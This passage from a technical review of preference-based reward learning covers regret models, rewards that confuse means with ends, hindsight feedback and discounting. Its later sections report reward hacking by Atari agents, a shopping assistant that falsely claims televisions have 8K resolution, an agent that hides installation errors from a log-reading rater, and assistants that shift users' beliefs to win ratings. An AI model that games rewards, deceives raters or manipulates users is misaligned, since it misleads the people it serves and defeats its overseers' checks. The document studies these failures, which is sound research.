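The human evidence is still narrow because it comes from one small task without chance events, and the participants had been taught the true reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) collected new answers in similar grid worlds, and people who received no special instructions again leaned towards regret. This supports the original finding, but it isn't an independent replication because several of the same researchers ran both studies.

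### When people misjudge the best move

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when people lack expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find, which makes it a partial test of the assumption. It provides little evidence about whether people can recognise good decisions in a medical treatment that lasts for months, or in a chess position that only a grandmaster understands.

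*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows how a mistaken belief can corrupt the learned reward. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid leads round to the right. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot moves left, towards a dead end. An algorithm that uses the true map, and models the person as knowing it too, will assign reward to the left edge itself.

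The paper proposes adding the person's own estimate of future reward to the partial return:

score = partial return + V(end)

V can be wrong. The algorithm learns it separately from the reward, so the mistake about the map can go into V and leave the reward correct. The paper proves that this works under certain consistency conditions, and its simulations recovered the reward from people with false beliefs. Regret and this score predict the same choices if nothing depends on chance, the clips start in the same state, there is no discounting and the person's estimates match the true values. (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar formula to study what happens when a learner mistakes anticipated reward for reward itself.)

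Assmus and colleagues also add an estimate of the future, but they base it on how the agent on screen is likely to continue. Suppose a weak chess player reaches a winning position that takes great skill to convert. V\* measures value under perfect play from there, so the position counts as a win. A viewer who expects the player to make mistakes would value it less. This approach requires less of people than regret does, since they don't need to know the best policy, but they still have to predict how the agent will behave.

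Regret is also harder to use in practice. Whenever the algorithm adjusts the reward, the best policy may change, so it has to estimate V\* and Q\* again. For the delivery task, Knox and colleagues worked out in advance what a set of policies would encounter, then used the best of those policies under each new reward as an approximation. They say doing this in complex tasks remains a challenge.

### Why the wrong formula often works

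Knox, in *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, asks why partial return has worked so well in practice if it describes people badly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give an answer. If people choose by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the number it learns for each step isn't the reward. It approximates the optimal advantage:

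A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best actions and negative for all others.

In the grid world with −1 per step, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 for bumping into a wall and −2 for a step away. An agent that uses these advantages as its reward still heads for the goal, and it learns faster because each reward shows immediately whether the action was good. The advantages are the original reward with potential-based shaping, using V\* as the potential. They also rank the two clumsy agents from the earlier example correctly, since two bumps add up to −2, and so does a step away followed by a step back.

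This depends on the best action in each state having a value of zero. Comparisons between equally long clips cannot ensure that, because adding the same constant to every learned number changes both clips' totals equally. Suppose all the learned numbers in the grid world are 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, so going back and forth earns 1 per round trip and the agent never reaches the goal.

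Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop.

One remedy is to let some clips continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step, which gives the algorithm a fixed zero to compare other steps with. This remedy moved the values of the best actions closer to zero, though not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action directly avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

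The same reasoning gives a new interpretation of chatbot training. Developers have often treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 even though the conversation continues. If raters choose by regret, the learned score already reflects how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. This interpretation requires raters to foresee those effects, and the experiments behind it used simulated preferences in grid worlds.

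### Changing how people answer

A designer could try to get people to form preferences that fit a chosen formula, rather than look for a formula that fits the preferences they already have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in three ways. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. In the rewording experiments, the control question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to use partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to use regret.

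| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
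| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Better |

The last column reflects how often the learned rewards led to nearly the best behaviour. This is weaker evidence than the shifts in people's answers, because the groups were small and the researchers judged the results from graphs, without a significance test.

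Showing people the numbers worked well, but it requires the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. Training is more practical. When people trained on one task moved to a new one with different rewards, those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and their answers fitted regret no better than the control group's. There was also less room for improvement, because even the control group's answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

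In the worse result in the table, people trained in partial return on the original task followed it closely, yet the algorithm learned a poorer reward from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. Training people to follow a formula helps little if their answers lack the information the algorithm needs.

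Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any luck. The question made answers fit regret significantly better but did not significantly improve their fit to the intended formula.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately collect judgments of both outcomes and decisions. For a lottery, people could judge that winning is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both kinds of judgment, provided each was labelled with the question the person had answered.

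## When a learned reward treats a means as an end

Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice fits two explanations. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may love ice cream but believe that vegetables are better for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

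*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want for their consequences. Designers who write rewards by hand often reward instrumental goals, as when they reward a self-driving car for overtaking. An algorithm that learns a reward from people's choices can also mistake instrumental goals for terminal ones, and even a small mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

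### Reward mixed with value

The paper considers tasks that never end and ranks policies by their average reward per step. The true reward in state s is r(s). Its value, V\*(s), is the expected sum of the best policy's future rewards from s, with that policy's long-run average reward subtracted from each one. A state can have a low reward and a high value if high rewards usually follow it.

A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

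c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V\*(s)

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. When β = 1, the learned reward is pure value. The constants c > 0 and k only rescale and shift the learned reward, which doesn't change how policies rank in a task that never ends.

### A three-state example

An agent can be in one of three states, a common state, an instrumental goal or a terminal goal, and it has two actions, "move" and "stay". Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with probability 1/100 and otherwise leaves the agent there. Moving from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

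The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and 20 at the terminal goal. The intended policy always moves. Each circuit takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward is wrong only at the instrumental goal, where it gives +1. Under this reward, a full circuit earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. Any learned reward above about 0.2 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

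Very little conflation is enough to produce an error of this size. The table sets the value of the common state to 0, since only differences in value matter.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

In this example, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves more generally that in the three-state task, however small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up earning −1 per step if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

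A small error does harm only because the wait is long. If moving from the common state always succeeded, a circuit would take three steps and appear to earn 7 per step, so a mistaken reward of +1 at the instrumental goal would do no harm.

Conflating means and ends adds V\* itself to the reward, so an agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects it again at every step. Potential-based shaping with V\* avoids this problem because the agent gains nothing from the shaping term by staying there.

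### How comparisons turn value into reward

The bootstrapped return is the score introduced earlier, the partial return plus the person's estimate of what will follow. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study what happens when people choose by bootstrapped return but the algorithm learns a reward as if they chose by partial return alone.

Suppose two clips start at the instrumental goal. In one the agent stays there, and in the other it moves to the terminal goal. The starting reward is the same in both, so the person's choice depends on the values of the end states, 18.6 and 19.8. The person chooses the second clip 77% of the time. From this the algorithm infers that the terminal goal's reward is only 1.2 higher than the instrumental goal's, when the true difference is 21. When the comparison is between staying in the common state and reaching the instrumental goal, it infers that the instrumental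 goal's reward is 18.6 higher than the common state's, so it has learned the table's value column as if it were the reward.

The paper proves that this happens in any environment with finitely many states, under these assumptions:

- People choose by bootstrapped return and make errors at the rates in the logistic formula. Their estimates of value can be wrong, in which case the algorithm learns the wrong values as rewards.
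- The algorithm uses the same formula but scores a clip by the rewards of its states, including the last one.
- Each pair shows two single steps from the same state. The starting reward therefore cancels, and the answers contain no information about it.
- A chain of comparisons links every state to every other. Otherwise the algorithm recovers values only within each linked group and cannot compare one group with another.
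- The data are unlimited, and the algorithm can assign any reward to any state. Collecting more answers of the same kind would therefore not help.

The learned reward must also depend only on the state. If it also depended on the action, and nothing was random, an agent could safely pick the highest-scoring action in each state.

If people's value estimates are correct, the learned reward makes the agent in the three-state task stay at the instrumental goal whenever the terminal reward is above about 1.01. That covers almost every case in which the terminal goal is worth reaching. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect severe misalignment with longer clips too, but their proof about learning from comparisons covers only single steps.

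### Learning goals and beliefs separately

The remedy in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, is to fit the reward r and the person's expectations V as separate functions:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(partial return₁ + V(end₁) − partial return₂ − V(end₂))

The designer then trains the agent on r alone.

The algorithm can tell the two apart because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. If both clips end in the same state, V cancels. In the three-state task, a designer could compare a step from the common state to the instrumental goal with a step that stays at the instrumental goal. The clips' scores differ only in the reward at the starting state, 0 for the first and −1 for the second, so a person who follows the formula prefers the first clip 73% of the time. The algorithm then learns that the instrumental goal is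 worse than the common state. The single-step pairs in the theorem instead cancel r and leave only V, so even the better model could not recover the reward from them.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over lotteries of endless trajectories. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must imagine every clip continuing under the same policy and rules, and the starting point must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. The imagined rules can be false. Under these conditions, if r and V together reproduce all the person's preferences between clips, then r is aligned.

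The person never has to compare lotteries. Short clips are enough if the person's errors follow the logistic formula, but without that assumption the method may need long ones. In Marklund and Van Roy's test with simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid, the algorithm needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At three to five seconds per comparison, this would take a person 12 to 21 hours.

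This test excluded pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Using only pairs that did end in the same state made learning faster, especially when the value estimates were large. A designer can choose such pairs in a small grid world, but two clips of a real robot will seldom end in exactly the same state.

The method also works if people ignore the future, because the algorithm can then set V to zero everywhere. It can fail if people choose by regret and have false beliefs about the environment. This is a serious limitation because, in the delivery-van experiments, regret described people's choices better than partial return did.

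V may also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one, and the short road is better only if the car can drive it without mistakes. If people revise their opinion of the car while labelling clips, no single V will fit all their answers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead assumes that the designer knows how the person forms beliefs, and works out what remains ambiguous about the person's goals.

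### Evidence from robots and Atari games

Both of Marklund's papers cite Christiano and colleagues as evidence that learned rewards can express value. In their experiment, a program made 1,400 comparisons between clips by adding up the true reward in each clip. Simulated robots trained on the resulting learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Human foresight cannot explain the result, because the program had no expectations about the future. A more likely explanation is that a comparison of whole clips doesn't show which step earned the reward, so the network also assigns reward to the steps leading up to it.

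Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) give vivid examples in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games with a mixture of expert demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Their reward network took only the screen as input, not the agent's action, similar to the state-only reward in the theorem. To test the learned rewards, they froze the reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

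In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. A video of one run shows a high predicted reward as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the ladder. In Private Eye, it paces back and forth under a window where a suspect is hiding. Sometimes it jumps and misses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* attributes these misses to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

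These loops look just like the three-state example, but they probably did not come from human foresight either. Ibarz and colleagues froze the best of several runs, and only the experiments in which a program compared game scores had several runs. They attribute the loops to imprecisely timed learned rewards. Whatever the cause, the loops are good evidence that agents exploit rewards that come too early.

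The experiments with human labels are closer to the theory, because people did reward a means and the agent pursued it at the expense of the end. Ibarz and colleagues told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. However, each game had only one run with a full set of human labels, and contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of comparisons.

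Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the learned reward. If labelling continued during training, judges could mark down a loop once it became common. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the judges were programs, which give an idle agent no credit. A person might still prefer the clip of the agent on the ladder if they expect it to fetch the key eventually, though they would probably change their mind after watching it wait there many times.

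### Where the problem is likely to occur

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that a task is vulnerable when some states offer high reward but can't be visited often, while others have high value and are easy to visit often but give rewards well below average. They say Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions because completing the level ends the game, while the ladder remains available indefinitely.

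They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute, and then builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward favours these short successes, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. In another example, people want an agent to shut down, but the agent gets reward for each step towards shutting down, so it has an incentive never to finish.

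They have no general theorem for complex environments that meet the two conditions. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. A designer can use the conditions to identify where conflation may cause problems, but not to determine how much is acceptable in a particular task.

A similar failure has appeared in language models. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a reward for each step of reasoning. Adding up these rewards encouraged the models to write preliminary thinking steps without solving the problem. The researchers replaced the sum with the lowest reward among the steps, so that writing more good steps could not raise the score. The models then performed about as well as models trained by checking final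 answers, after 30% as many training steps. The step rewards came from a model trained on human judgments of whether each step was correct, so expectations about later steps need not have caused the failure.

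## Assistants judged before their advice has played out

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the answer immediately, but won't know how good the advice was until the television arrives. The rating therefore includes a prediction, as it does when someone judges a short clip that ends before the outcome. Here the answer also influences the prediction, so an assistant trained on such ratings can earn more reward by making people expect too much.

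Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs that real users' first ratings can differ from their later judgments. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases where it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But in data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They may not be the people who gave the thumbs-up, and some users may simply like to defer to an assistant.

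### A shopping assistant trained on first impressions

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which they could measure the gap directly. Each customer chooses among three products of one kind, such as televisions, and has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant sees a full list of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. The true utility of the conversation depends on what the customer does next:

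- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a product that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,500 for an 8K television when another costs $1,000 therefore scores 0.67.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A large language model played the customers and made the comparisons. When the simulated customers judged each conversation as soon as it ended, the assistant's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. In one example, the assistant told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

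### Showing the rater what happens next

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences before asking for a rating. The simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates how the purchase turns out, and the rater sees the result before comparing conversations. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't need the assistant's answer as input, so a misleading answer can change what the customer buys without making the purchase turn out better.

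With this feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The method still worked when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, although its simulations were less accurate and true utility was 0.12. But simulation errors can do harm. If the simulator wrongly assumed that one brand had every feature, the assistant could earn reward by steering customers towards that brand.

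The discount factor determines how far ahead the simulation has to go. Suppose the rater sees N steps of consequences. Liang and colleagues show that everything after that can change the difference in return between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

The rater has to see 21 steps before this limit drops below the range of a single step's reward when γ = 0.9, and 458 steps when γ = 0.99.

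Liang and colleagues also tested two assistants on 200 people, using a newer small model. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a short menu and read answers the assistant had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

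| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants' first ratings were almost the same, while the differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that people can miss a serious fault when they rate an assistant immediately. However, nobody spent any money, and the researchers could show at once whether a purchase had gone wrong by revealing a single fact. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer wrongly told that no product was suitable would have had no reason to lower the rating.

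### Asking again two days later

Real consequences take longer to appear. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose having people rate the same answer twice, immediately and after they have had a chance to act on it. Their browser extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation falls under one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, BITE prompts the user to rate qualities including accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness.

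BITE then checks the user's Gmail for a related message. After a conversation about a holiday, a booking confirmation might prompt the second rating. The email has to fall under the same topic as the conversation, and more than half of all the different words in the two texts combined have to appear in both. If each text has 100 different words, they need to share at least 67. A rule this strict probably misses many related emails, and it can also match unrelated ones that use the same vocabulary.

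At the second rating, BITE shows the original question and answer with a summary of what the user did in between. It stores visited sites, page titles and times in the user's own browser. Each time, it asks permission to share only the records of relevant sites visited between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight people who tried it wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

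Those eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace rule based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the rule had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the subject.

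Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities for change, and only the drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With so few people, this is weak evidence that trust generally declines. The study does show that people can reconsider an answer when something reminds them of it. It did not measure whether the advice worked, and nobody has yet trained a model on the ratings.

### Raters who see only the log

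Waiting doesn't help if the rater never sees the part that went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it by adding a short instruction to its command. A failed CUDA installation then looks the same as no attempt.

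The table uses a penalty of 1 for hiding an error. It assumes that when the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has hidden a failure.

| What happened | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Installed drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Installed drivers and stopped | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

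The −2 is the average of 1 and −5, the two possibilities the rater can't tell apart. Hiding a failure raises its apparent return by 2 but lowers the true return by 1. An agent trained on these judgments will hide errors unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6 (about 83%).

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. If the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, they will estimate the return from stopping at −4.4. The agent then gets a better rating by attempting the installation with errors visible, although the true expected return of doing so is −2.5.

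Lang and colleagues call hiding the error "deceptive inflation" and making the needless attempt "overjustification". They prove that one or the other must occur if what the rater sees depends only on what happened and training with unlimited comparisons favours some policy over the truly best one. Compared with the best policy, the favoured one must either make the rater overestimate it more or give up some true return to avoid being underestimated.

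An algorithm can learn a better policy if it knows what raters believe when they see each log. In four small tests, accounting for those beliefs produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these results to luck. Some information is missing from raters' comparisons no matter how well the algorithm models the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases.

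### Advice that changes what people want

The customer in the shop wants an 8K television throughout and only learns more about the one they bought. Advice can also change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who can be shown conspiracy theories. Before seeing any, he would rate being shown them at −100 and doing nothing at 0. Afterwards he believes them and rates seeing more at +100.

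If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. In an endless task with discounting, the total from influencing him is positive for any γ above 0.5. If Bob instead judges everything at the end, a single step is enough to get a positive rating, because by then he believes the theories.

This is a problem for hindsight feedback, which also relies on a person's later view. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training of chatbots on human comparisons already resembles judgment by the final self, because raters look back over what the model has written. Simulating outcomes removes an assistant's incentive to mislead people about what will happen, but not its incentive to make them easier to please. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast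 food. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health, she could end up truly satisfied with a bad diet, and would then rate the assistant highly in hindsight.

Relying on Alice's original preferences would protect her request, but the same rule can prevent people from changing for the better. If someone begins therapy endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that follows those first preferences may encourage the patterns. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about models trained on preferences that stay fixed while users and the world change.

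Making a system plan less far ahead helps in some cases and hurts in others. If Bob rates each step as it happens, a system that considers only the next step has no incentive to influence him. But such a system may choose clickbait, which gets attention but later loses the user's trust, while one that plans further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. One of the cautious rules permits only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out any action at all.

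### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences vary with the situation and over time. An assistant that only satisfies preferences has no principled way to choose between Alice's earlier and later requests. An assistant also should not satisfy some preferences, such as a wish to hurt someone.

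Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an assistant to the standards of its role, as agreed by the people it affects. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, help them make hard choices without deciding for them, let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. The researchers argue that current training already works partly this way, because a rater who judges whether an answer is truthful or harmless is applying a standard, regardless of which answer they would enjoy.

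This leaves open who sets the standards. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but warns that people with harmful values could negotiate harmful norms. It proposes minimum requirements that no agreement could override.

The objection is also weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for shopping or travel planning, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality. Liang and colleagues' shop is such a task, so their results don't depend on settling what an assistant should do for Alice.

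Even when the aim is to align an assistant with norms, later judgments contain information that immediate ones lack. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe people's reported preferences as information about what those people care about. A customer who discovers that a television isn't 8K has evidence that the assistant broke a norm of honesty, and no rating given before the delivery could have reflected that evidence. The same goes for the participant who learned that the workplace rule had been repealed.

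Later ratings are harder to interpret when the person's values have changed too. A designer could ask separately what happened and how satisfied the person is, and keep the earlier rating for comparison. BITE already collects both ratings without treating either as correct. These steps wouldn't settle whether to follow Alice's earlier or later values, but they could reveal that her standards had changed.

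### The cost of waiting

Waiting makes judgments scarce. BITE obtained a second rating for 39% of the conversations it recorded, or about nine second ratings per person in two weeks. At that rate, more than 1,100 people would need two weeks to provide as many ratings as Liang and colleagues had training comparisons. The ratings also arrive late. Two days may be long enough to check a homework answer, but career advice may take years to judge, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

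It also becomes harder to tell which answer deserves the credit or blame. One of BITE's participants used a chatbot's travel plan to choose sights and hotels, but changed the schedule and consulted other services. If the trip had gone badly, the fault could have been in the original plan, the changes or the other services. An email related to the advice doesn't prove that the person followed it.

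Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) identify the same difficulty in *Position*, which calls for assistants designed to support long-term well-being. As the time horizon grows, feedback becomes sparser and noisier, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as immediate approval. They want developers to measure delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals, but acknowledge that these require follow-up and are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

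Simulation quickly produces many judgments, each tied to a known conversation. It is most convincing when the outcome is easy to work out, such as whether a television has a certain feature. Predicting how a conversation about a marriage will affect someone a year later is much harder. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

An easier option is to have raters forecast the long-term benefit. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters compared a model trained to give better advice with the original. The retrained model had a 49.5% chance of ranking higher on immediate preference and a 56.3% chance on expected longer-term help. People can evidently separate the two questions, but the study did not follow anyone to check whether the forecasts were right.

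## Discounting in a controller that decides ten times a second

The discount factor determines how much a delayed outcome counts in training, and it applies per step rather than per second. Driving controllers often choose an action every 100 milliseconds, so a one-minute drive takes 600 steps. Over that many steps, even a discount factor close to 1 can remove nearly all the weight from outcomes at the end of the drive. Knox recommends calculating how long a reward takes to fall to 10% of its full weight.

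A reward n steps away has the weight γⁿ. Setting γⁿ = 0.1 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps, and multiplying by the step length Δt gives the time:

time to 10% = Δt × ln 0.1 / ln γ

For γ = 0.99, this is 0.1 × (−2.303) / (−0.01005) ≈ 22.9 seconds.

| γ | Time to 10% | Time to 1% | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 s | 4.4 s | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 23 s | 46 s | 0.24% |
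| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s | 55% |

When γ is near 1, ln γ is close to −(1 − γ), so dividing 1 − γ by ten makes the horizon about ten times longer. The small increase from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore extends the controller's horizon from seconds to minutes.

### A crash penalty one minute away

At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 for a crash one minute away counts for 50 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12 now. Discounting doesn't stop the car from braking, because the same penalty counts for 41 two seconds before impact, but it does affect decisions with later consequences, such as whether to set out in fog.

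Suppose a car receives a reward of 0.05 per step for making progress and a penalty of 50 for crashing, and every drive ends in a crash after a minute, or 600 steps. Without discounting, the drive returns 30 − 50 = −20, so the car should stay parked for a return of 0. With γ = 0.99, the progress adds 4.99 and the crash subtracts 0.12, so the car should set out.

The same discount factor can also make a car more cautious. In the earlier driving example, with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, the break-even rate was one crash in six drives. Suppose the trip lasts a minute and any crash happens halfway. At γ = 0.99, arrival counts for only 0.024 at the start, while a crash counts for −2.45 because it comes sooner. The break-even rate drops to about one crash in 103 drives, so neither the penalty alone nor γ alone shows how much risk an objective accepts.

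### The same factor with different step lengths

The appendix to Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards lists the step length and discount factor for most of its ten tasks. Most used γ = 0.99, but their steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to two seconds. The last column applies the formula above.

| Task | Step length | γ | Time to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving with turn commands | 100 ms | 0.9 | 2.2 s |
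| Racing game | 33 ms | 0.99 | 7.6 s |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 100 ms | 0.99 | 23 s |
| Junction with a blocked view | 200 ms | 0.99 | 46 s |
| Roundabout | 400 ms | 0.99 | 92 s |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | About 1 s | 0.99 | 229 s |
| Lane changing without collisions | 2 s | 0.99 | 458 s |
| Driving through a crowd | 100 ms | 1 | Never |

The task with the motion planner has a crash penalty of 50. Its agent decides only about once a second, so a crash one minute away counts for 27, instead of the 0.12 it would count for at ten decisions a second.

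Changing the step length can also reverse an agent's preference. Consider an agent with γ = 0.99 per step that can have a reward of 1 now or 2 in a minute. With 100-millisecond steps, the later reward is worth 0.005 now, so the agent takes the 1, but with one-second steps it is worth 1.09, so the agent waits.

A designer who changes the step length can keep the same rate of discounting per second with

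γ_new = γ_old^(Δt_new / Δt_old)

A discount factor of 0.99 per 100-millisecond step is equivalent to 0.904 per one-second step. Rewards given at every step also need scaling, because halving the step length doubles how often the agent receives them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* multiplies its lane-alignment reward and time penalty by the step length. It doesn't scale its penalties for speeding and harsh acceleration this way, so with shorter steps they would grow relative to the collision penalty.

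### Two loops

Knox uses a small endless task to show that γ can change which policy is best. From a state s, the agent can go round a loop on the left or one on the right, and each takes two steps. The left loop pays 1 and then 0, while the right loop pays 0 and then 2. An agent that always makes the same choice gets one of these returns:

left: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

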